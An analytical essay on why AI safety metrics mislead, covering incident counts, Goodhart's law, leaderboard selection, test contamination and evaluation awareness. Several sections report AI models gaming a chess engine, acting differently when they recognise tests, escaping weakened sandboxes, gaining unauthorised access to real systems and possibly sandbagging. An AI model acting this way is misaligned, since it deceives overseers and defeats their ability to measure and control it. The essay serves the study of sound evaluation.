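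### Counting AI incidents

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up 56% from 149 the year before. Its figures came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build largely from news reports. Rising totals may mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, as people often argue, but they would also rise if journalists took more interest in AI incidents.

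The expected number of recorded incidents is roughly

use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded.

Suppose that over two years people use AI twice as much, each use becomes a third less likely to cause harm, and the share of harmful events that reaches the database rises from 10% to 20%. The database's count rises by a factor of 2 × 2/3 × 2, or about 2.7, while the actual number of harmful events rises by a third. That one-third increase matters to anyone responsible for the total damage. But someone using the count to judge whether today's systems are safer to use than those of two years ago would wrongly conclude that they are more dangerous.

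News coverage also affects which harms enter the record. A chatbot that gives a celebrity absurd advice may lead to hundreds of articles, while a hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants may lead to none, because the applicants never learn why they were rejected. A lawsuit or leak can add many older harms to the record at once. Editors can merge several articles about one event into a single incident, but they can't include events that nobody wrote about.

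Compulsory reporting makes the count less dependent on the news, but the count jumps when a new duty takes effect because events that were already happening now have to be reported. California's new channel for critical safety incidents could produce such a jump in its first years, which would not mean that safety had suddenly declined. Later changes to the reporting criteria can shift the count again.

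Even when reporting is compulsory, companies differ in how well they detect incidents. In the first ten months of the federal crash-reporting order, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they could send it crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. A manufacturer that installed better crash detection would report more crashes and look more dangerous.

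The same difficulty applies when AI companies report on their own systems. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026 and, according to The Indian Express, will now publish such reports regularly. A rival that published none would have a count of zero, but that would not show that its models behave better.

Six cases are also too few to show a trend. If the next batch contained nine, chance alone could easily explain the rise, even with no change in detection or candour. OpenAI could make later batches easier to interpret by publishing with each one how much work its agents did in the period, what share of that work the company monitored, and what makes a case serious enough to write up.

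It would also help to know who found each case. If outsiders found most of them, OpenAI's own monitoring must have missed a good deal. A claim that OpenAI's monitors had found 97% of the published cases would be less reassuring than it sounds because, like Facebook's proactive rate, it would leave out cases that nobody found. For now, the accounts of what each model did are likely to be more informative than the number of accounts, much as Waymo's list of causes was more informative than its mileage.

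## What happens when a metric becomes a target

A count can mislead even when nobody is trying to change it. Once sales, bonuses or a regulator's approval depend on it, people also have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest, which may do nothing for safety.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to try to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of what appears to be the British economist Charles Goodhart's own account, the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

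Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, was reprinted in a book in 1984. Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so allows no exceptions.

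Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

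One of Campbell's examples was the American body count in Vietnam. Estimates of enemy casualties had been wildly inflated, so commanders switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield, which was more conservative and easier to verify. The military then began judging units by the count. Campbell argued that this gave soldiers a new goal of having bodies to count and contributed to the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

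Campbell's law covers a kind of damage that Goodhart's law does not. If a company pays its safety staff according to the refusal rate, Goodhart's law predicts that the rate will become a worse guide to safety. Under Campbell's law, the safety work itself may also suffer, for example because staff stop investigating dangers that the rate doesn't capture.

### Four ways a target can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. They distinguish four ways this can go wrong, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together. They add that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell were discussing, because neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law originally had a formal statement. A chatbot's refusal rate on harmful requests can illustrate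 all four categories.

In the regressional case, a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest refusal rate. Part of that version's lead is luck on the particular prompts in the test. It is probably better than the average version, but by less than the difference in their scores.

An extremal failure occurs when a relationship that held over the usual range of scores no longer holds at extreme scores. Among models that refuse between 60% and 90% of harmful requests, those that refuse more may well cause less harm. But a model might reach 99.9% by refusing anything that mentions a poison, including a question from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as people optimise it further.

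A causal failure happens when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose companies with high refusal rates have seen little misuse, mainly because they also employ large teams to investigate suspicious accounts. A company that trains its model to refuse more, without hiring such a team, will have a higher refusal rate but about as much misuse as before.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, the reward model may learn to rate longer answers higher, and the chatbot then learns to write longer answers that are no better.

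Adversarial failures involve a second party with goals of its own. If a government approves models faster when they refuse 99% of a known set of prompts, developers may train on those prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant call a perverse response to an incentive a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

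The model being tested can also game the metric. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess software after inferring that they couldn't win by legal moves. Similarly, a model that recognises a safety test could behave well only during the test.

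Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For instance, adding more prompts reduces the effect of chance on a refusal score, but doesn't help much if the developer has trained on those prompts.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let *G* be a version's true refusal rate across all the harmful requests that real users make. Let *M* be its score on the test, so that

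*M* = *G* + *N*,

where *N* is random error that averages zero and doesn't depend on *G*. Write *μ* for the average true rate among all the versions. The developer wants to know the expected value of *G* for a version that scores *m*.

Start by splitting *G* into a part that the score predicts and a remainder, *R*:

*G* − *μ* = *k*(*M* − *μ*) + *R*.

Choose *k* so that *R* has no correlation with *M*, which requires *k* = cov(*G*, *M*) / var(*M*). Because the error is independent of the true rate, cov(*G*, *M*) is just var(*G*), and var(*M*) is var(*G*) + var(*N*). Therefore

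*k* = var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*)).

If *G* and *N* both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve), then *R* is independent of *M* and averages zero at every score. This leaves

expected *G*, given a score of *m* = *μ* + *k*(*m* − *μ*).

Since *k* is less than 1, the best estimate of a version's true rate is closer to the average than its score is. Suppose the versions average 80%, their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the test error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Then *k* is 16 / (16 + 9), or 0.64. A version that scores 90% has an expected true rate of 80 + 0.64 × 10, or 86.4%, so on average 3.6 points of its 10-point lead are luck.

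With four times as many prompts, the standard deviation of the error would fall to 1.5 points, which would raise *k* to 0.88 and the expected true rate to 88.8%. But *k* also depends on how much the versions' true rates differ. If those rates had a standard deviation of only 1 point, *k* on the original test would be 0.1, and a version that scored 5 points above average would have an expected true rate only half a point above average.

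*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal among the top scores. Both are right, since the correction removes the expected overestimate from a top score but doesn't make the test more precise. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged. With normal errors, the version with the highest score has the highest expected true rate, so the developer should still choose it.

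### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being rare. A normally distributed error lands more than five standard deviations above its average about once in 3.5 million tries. Very large errors are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, so most of the highest-scoring candidates may have them.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens to the goal as a metric is used to select a smaller and smaller share of candidates. They found that the effect on the goal depends mainly on how common very large errors in the metric are.

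| Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection on the expected goal |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a normally distributed goal | Keeps rising, but more slowly than the score |
| Exponential, with a goal limited to a fixed range | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law, with a goal limited to a fixed range | Rises, then falls back to the average for an unselected candidate |
| Power law with a heavier tail for worse candidates | Can eventually become worse without limit |

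The power-law result seems paradoxical, since a higher score ought never to be bad news. The reason is that with power-law errors, a candidate that needs a larger error to pass a threshold will also overshoot the threshold by more. For a power law with exponent *β*, errors of at least *x* have an average size of

*x* × (*β* − 1) / (*β* − 2).

With *β* at 3.5, errors above *x* average about 1.67 times *x*. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality, from 0 to 1, plus an error, and that the developer accepts only scores above 10. A worthless candidate needs an error above 10 to pass, so the worthless candidates that pass score 16.7 on average. A perfect candidate needs an error above only 9, so the perfect candidates that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. Among the candidates that pass, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average than the perfect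 ones.

The square root of *k* is the correlation between the metric and the goal, which was 0.8 in the refusal example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with power-law errors, even a metric with a correlation of 0.9 could become counterproductive when selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is around the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their equivalent rule for normal errors, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 would stay useful down to about the best candidate in 50 billion. These thresholds are rough and come from simple models, but they show that a high correlation is weak evidence that a metric is safe to maximise.

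El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have seen before. The metric for user satisfaction underestimated how quickly their tastes shift. Across 100,000 possible settings of the program, the metric's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The best setting had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the metric had a true score of 986, less than 2% as much. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

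If the goal is to limit harm, the gap between a refusal rate and the goal has no obvious maximum, even though the rate can't exceed 100%. This is because the rate doesn't measure how severe each failure is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the possibility that a metric has a ceiling while the actual outcome can be extremely bad, but they call this discussion speculative. Most of their theorems assume that the gap doesn't depend on the goal, and here it clearly would. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), by Majka and El-Mhamdi, extends the theory beyond that assumption.

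Maier and colleagues apply these results to the training of general-purpose AI. They distinguish three regimes. Further optimisation of the metric still helps in the benign regime, is useless in the weak regime and does harm in the strong regime. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default because a training objective leaves out many things people care about, so the gap between objective and intention can grow in many directions. Because nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle, for instance by stopping training early.

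This is a reasonable argument for caution, but Maier and colleagues have not shown by measurement that any AI system's errors have heavy tails. It also matters less that evaluators can't find the breaking point in advance if they can measure the outcome as they go. A developer that samples real conversations every month can notice when unsafe answers stop falling while the refusal score keeps rising. The argument is strongest for catastrophic harms, which are too rare to give that kind of warning.

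### Publishing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a website now run by the company LMArena, scores AI models by having people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

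Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If each score is the same true value plus an independent normal error, the best of 27 scores has an even chance of exceeding the true value by more than about 1.95 standard deviations, and exceeds it by 2.0 on average. The average is about 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.2 for the best of 50, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

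Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted the same Cohere model to the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation of the error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would have scored around 22 points too high. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

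LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The company estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. It also objects that the simulations by Singh and colleagues depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. This objection seems right, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and those figures can't both follow from the same assumption.

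LMArena says that private testing also helps companies find their best model. This is true when the versions differ, and the shrinkage formula gives the share of the gain that is real. If true quality and test error each have a standard deviation of 11 points, *k* is 0.5. The top-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 31 points above the average version but actually be about 16 points better. The company would get a better model, but its inflated score would be unfair to a rival that submitted only one version.

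Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that the Arena's first response did not address this selection. He argued that letting companies submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best encourages them to game the system. LMArena responded to the complaint of favouritism by saying that any company may test privately if there is capacity, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. New votes are a good remedy because they played no part in choosing the best version. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would require the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

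Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can inflate a safety score without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer has 27 versions that each refuse 95% of harmful requests, and tests each on a different random sample of 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the highest score will be about 96.4%. That version's failure rate will seem to be 3.6%, more than a quarter lower than the true 5%. If all the versions answer the same prompts, they will share much of the error and the inflation will be smaller. Readers can judge the inflation only if the developer says how many versions it tested and whether it retested the one it chose.

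### Training toward a safety test

Developers can also raise a score by training the model to refuse the test prompts or similar ones. The score rises whether the model learns what makes the requests dangerous or learns superficial features that the examples happen to share, such as blunt wording or the standard phrases of a known jailbreak.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of all harmful requests, and that 10% of the harmful requests in real use resemble the test prompts. Training raises refusals to 99% for requests that resemble the test and to 82% for the others. The test score rises by 19 points, while the refusal rate in real use rises to

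0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 82% = 83.7%,

a gain of 3.7 points. The gain is real, but the published score overstates it fivefold.

Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason to train on data that resembles a test. When testers find a jailbreak that works, the developer ought to train the model to resist it, and the model becomes safer if that resistance extends to other wordings. However, the developer can no longer use the original prompts to check whether it does.

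The best experimental evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained versions of a model on the same amount of data while varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that this is weak evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and an AI model judges the answers. The objection is fair, but this design makes the experiment more relevant to safety scores, since many safety tests also use fixed prompts and an automatic grader.

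Developers have also reported test questions leaking into training data by accident. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed several such cases, and researchers found similar contamination for Meta's Llama 2, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026). Both models are from 2023, and the tests were general benchmarks.

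The evidence on current models' safety scores is mostly indirect. Companies have the motive and the means to train toward these tests, and Cotra suspects that they may have done so. But companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who sees a refusal score rise from 0.95 to 0.99 usually can't tell how much of that rise would also appear on new prompts. Someone with access to the model could find out by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores on the two sets.

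### English hospital targets

The English health service's experience in the early 2000s is a useful test of whether targets always ruin measures, because its targets came with severe penalties and researchers documented both the cheating and the results. If targets always did, regulators would do best never to attach consequences to a safety metric. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the system in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

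From 2001 the government rated each hospital organisation from zero to three stars, mainly on whether it met a small number of targets, many of them for waiting times. It published the ratings, and managers of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this approach "targets and terror".

Some organisations gamed the targets. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some slower times to less than eight minutes. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time.

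The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost some of their vision because of the delays. This fits Campbell's law closely, since the target made the hospital's care worse even though its figures for new patients may have been accurate.

Waiting times nevertheless fell. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. If half of that improvement had been false, the true share would still have fallen to about 14%. Long waits for planned operations also became much rarer in England. There was no comparable fall in Wales or Scotland, which did not impose the same penalties. This comparison isn't conclusive by itself, because English managers also had more reason to falsify their records. But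 auditors who spot-checked the waiting lists of 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood caution that nobody audited the figures systematically enough to say how much of the reported improvement was real.

Strathern's version of the law is therefore too strong. The waiting-time figures became less trustworthy, but they still carried a good deal of information about waiting times. Campbell himself thought some indicators, such as the census and the American cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion. The targets did the most damage to the use of waiting times as a sign of a hospital's overall quality.

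AI safety scores are probably easier to corrupt than hospital waiting times. A long wait itself harms patients, so a hospital that really shortens its waits has helped them. Patients also know roughly how long they waited and can contradict a false record. A refusal rate, however, is only a proxy for harm, and people injured by a dangerous answer may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Targets for AI companies seem most likely to work when the metric measures something close to the harm itself and outsiders can check it, as with driverless car crashes.

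### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues use the term "measurement trap" for the way AI companies and their models learn what evaluators look for and get better at passing tests without necessarily becoming safer. They compare it with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. In their view, AI makes the problem worse because a company can feed test results directly into training without anyone having to work out how to beat the test.

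Testing a model does not in itself retrain it, so claims that models adapt while evaluators are testing them overstate how automatic the process is. A developer has to use the results, either to train the next version or to choose which version to release. Rules on how developers use test results could therefore reduce this adaptation, even if better tests alone would not.

Gasser and colleagues want institutions to examine their own metrics as carefully as they examine AI systems. They propose "reflexive oversight", in which engineers, independent researchers and the people affected meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, instead of only checking whether a number has gone up. They also want regulators to use several metrics that constrain one another, because a gain on one dimension can hide a loss on another in a single combined score.

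One proposal is that when a metric stops working, oversight bodies should not only replace it but also find out why it failed and whether their other metrics rely on the same assumption. Signs that a metric is failing include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test results that improve while real outcomes don't. The proposal would also give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still works.

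The hospital figures give some reason to doubt Gasser and colleagues' claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure. Sunset clauses still make sense, because nobody can know in advance which metrics will hold up, so all of them should be checked. A metric that passes its review can continue unchanged, which preserves the long series needed to see trends. But reviews require data on real outcomes, which are scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release remains less developed than testing before it.

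Their preference for procedures over fixed numbers is more debatable. A company can hold a review meeting every quarter, invite all the right people and change nothing, and a record of the meeting is only an activity measure. Fixed targets at least let outsiders see when an organisation has failed. English hospitals shortened their waits under a system that relied on a few published numbers and serious consequences for poor results. However, the Bristol hospital might have restored its follow-up appointments sooner if somebody had regularly asked who was being harmed.

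## Why a fixed test loses meaning as models change

A fixed test can become a worse measure of real outcomes even if nobody tries to raise the score. Every few months, developers replace their models with ones trained on newer text and sold for new kinds of work, while the test's prompts, grader and pass mark stay the same. The test then covers less and less of what the models do in real use.

### Saturation

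A test is saturated when systems score so close to its limit that it no longer separates them. Suppose one model refuses 99.5% of 1,000 harmful prompts and its successor refuses 99.8%, a drop from five failures to two. If those were their true rates, the successor would give 60% fewer unsafe answers.

The test can't show whether that improvement is real. If the two models were equally safe, each of the seven failures would be as likely to come from one as from the other, like seven tosses of a coin. Seven tosses can fall in 128 ways. The second model gets none of the failures in one of those ways, one failure in 7 and two failures in 21. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is therefore

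2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 128 = 45%.

The number of prompts needed to detect an improvement grows as failures become rarer. Write *p* for the older model's failure rate, and suppose the newer one's is 60% lower, or 0.4*p*. The gap between them is 0.6*p*, and with *n* prompts for each model the variance of the measured gap is about 1.4*p*/*n* when *p* is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide, which gives

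*n* ≈ 2.8² × 1.4*p* / (0.6*p*)² ≈ 30/*p*.

With *p* at 0.5%, the developer needs about 6,000 prompts per model. If the older model had refused 80% of prompts and the newer one 92%, failures would also have fallen by 60%, but about 130 prompts per model would have been enough.

Grading errors also matter more as failure rates approach zero. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. Suppose an older model gives unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and a newer one 0.2%, and the grader misses half of all unsafe answers and wrongly fails 0.3% of safe ones. The recorded failure rates would be about 0.55% and 0.40%, so a 60% reduction in failures would appear to be only 27%. Three quarters of the newer model's recorded failures would be grading mistakes.

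When OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, it acknowledged that older methods become "ineffective at showing meaningful differences (something we call saturation)", in a statement quoted by eWEEK. Most of its models had the same refusal score but differed widely in how well they resisted the StrongReject jailbreaks, so the easier refusal test no longer distinguished between them.

### Accidental contamination

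Contamination occurs when test items enter a model's training data, which can happen even when no one tries to train toward the test. Researchers publish their prompts so that others can repeat the work, and people copy them into papers, code repositories and forum posts. A developer that collects training text from the web may collect the prompts too.

Write *c* for the share of test prompts that a model saw in training, and suppose it learned to handle all of those correctly. If *q* is its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind, the test shows a failure rate of

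(1 − *c*) × *q*.

If *q* stayed at 5% while *c* rose from zero to 40% over several generations, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 3%, but the models would be no safer on new prompts. The fall could look like steady progress because each generation trains on a more recent copy of the web, which contains more copies of the test prompts.

Leaked test questions have a less predictable effect on a safety test than on a mathematics test, where a leak usually gives away the answers. A model trained on a page that quotes a jailbreak and explains why it is dangerous might become wary of that wording, but it might learn to comply if the page shows the jailbreak succeeding. In either case, the score would be a poorer measure of how the model responds to requests it hasn't seen.

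Outsiders can rarely measure *c*, and even the developer may miss translated or reworded test items if it searches its training data only for exact matches. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data, which reduces contamination but means new scores can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that has read about safety tests may also learn to recognise them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, and it matters if the model then behaves differently. Write *a* for the share of test cases that the model recognises, *t* for its failure rate on those, and *u* for its failure rate in real use. If the model treats the tests it doesn't recognise as real use, then

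observed failure rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

With *a* at zero, the test measures *u* exactly. As *a* rises, the observed rate moves toward *t*, although nothing has changed for users.

On a fixed test, *a* tends to rise with each model generation. OpenAI says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Later models may therefore recognise a setting as artificial even if earlier models treated it as real.

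*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Agents are given routine tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the researchers have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help them finish.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. The two older models' reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 29% and 36% of scenarios, compared with 43% to 67% for the four newer models.

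Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in real use and never fails when it recognises a test. If *a*, the share of tests it recognises, rises from 29% to 67%, the observed failure rate falls by more than half, from 1.42% to 0.66%, even though the failure rate in real use is still 2%.

The Claude models' behaviour on the test improved by much more than that. Mythos 5, one of the older models, misused what it found outside in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Clubic reports that the researchers don't know whether the caution comes from suspicion or from training.

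If Mythos 5 recognised 36% of the tests and never misused anything in those, then by the formula its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 25.8% / 0.64, or about 40%. A model with the same habits that recognised 67% of the tests would have an observed rate of about 13%. It would have to recognise about 96% to get down to 1.6%. The newer models may recognise more tests than they mention, so suspicion could explain more of the fall, but the stated rates alone leave much of it unexplained.

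Nobody has a reliable way to measure how often models recognize a test without saying so. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company is building more realistic scenarios from real internal transcripts and considers its current ways of measuring awareness imperfect.

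METR (2026) raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results. It also noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

Models can behave worse when they know somebody is testing them, although people usually worry about the opposite. OpenAI found, somewhat to its surprise, that models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how somebody will assess them) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. If such a model fails 4% of the tests it recognises and 2% of the time in real use, a rise in *a*, the share of tests it recognises, from 29% to 67% increases the observed failure rate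 from about 2.6% to 3.3%.

One reason may be that a model considers an action harmless if it believes its environment is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later ran two newer models through a simulated version of one incident. They took harmful actions less often than the original model, but Anthropic still called the rates concerning. Every time they took such an action, they had first stated that the environment was simulated.

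Anthropic is cautious about applying that result to the real world, because the rerun really was a simulation. But the original incidents show that evaluators can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought it was in a test, since a model that takes risks in simulations is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for one.

A model that detects it is being tested for dangerous abilities might also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability, and so appear too weak to need strong safeguards.

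NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. In OpenAI's production comparison, however, models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so a score can remain useful for ranking models after it has stopped giving the right failure rate.

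### From single questions to long tasks

A refusal test with one question and one answer suits a chatbot that people use for single questions. It is much less informative about long conversations, and even less informative about agents that run commands and use other software.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's experience of designing, running and reporting such tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including the severity of that harm. This covers both people who want harmful material and people who ask with harmless intent, for example about the right dose of a drug, but could be hurt by a bad answer.

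Business Standard reports that the company recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

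Anthropic's reason for testing whole conversations is that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 0.5% of first messages, and the rate doubles with each further message, reaching 8% on the fifth. The share of five-message conversations with at least one unsafe answer is

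1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92) = 14.7%.

A single-question test would give this model a score of 99.5%.

Cisco, a networking company that sells security products, tested the same group of models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for several messages. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so readers can't multiply a single-message score by a standard factor to get a conversation score.

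Agents can take many more steps. If each step independently has the same small chance *f* of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a task of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | With *f* at 0.1% | With *f* at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

In real tasks, mistakes at different steps aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may repeat one mistake fifty times, so for the same error rate per step, more tasks would be free of mistakes than the table suggests. But if a developer's customers move from ten-step tasks to hundred-step tasks, harm per task can still rise several-fold while the model's score on each step stays the same.

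Agents can also do harm while carrying out harmless requests. The tasks in Anthropic's sandbox test were routine maintenance, and a safe agent would do them, or stop and report that it lacked the access it needed. Mythos 5's misuse rate of 25.8% came from how it pursued these tasks. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests would not measure this behaviour, however many prompts it contained.

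OpenAI has added tests for this kind of failure. Its GPT-6.2 system cards cover agents that bypass explicit denials, take destructive actions, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI says it is still working to cover longer interactions and more of the software in which its models run.

These newer tests are harder to keep fixed and harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation at each step. A simulated user adds another. If an evaluator replaces the model that plays the user with a more persuasive one, the tested model's score may fall even though that model hasn't changed. Keeping the old simulated user avoids this problem, but it may represent real attackers less well over time.

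### The model tested and the product in use

A chatbot or agent that people use is usually a model plus safeguards, such as instructions from the developer and classifiers that block dangerous answers. A test may include all, some or none of these safeguards. If the developer changes them without changing the test, the score can remain accurate for the model alone but become a poor measure of the product's safety.

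In a hypothetical example, a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers, so users receive unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful requests. The next version gives unsafe answers to only 1%, but the developer removes the filter because it slows the product down. The published score, which is measured without the filter, improves from 98% to 99%, while the share of harmful requests for which users receive unsafe answers rises fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%.

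The sandbox test shows how much configuration can change a real model's results. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Clubic reports that in one experiment, the researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. The newest models had reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios before the change and did so in about 2% or fewer afterward, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A safety report could correctly give either set of figures, but readers would need to know which configuration they described.

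*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show how much damage a model could do if somebody got round its safeguards or stole it, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work. Most companies at the time reported only one of the two.

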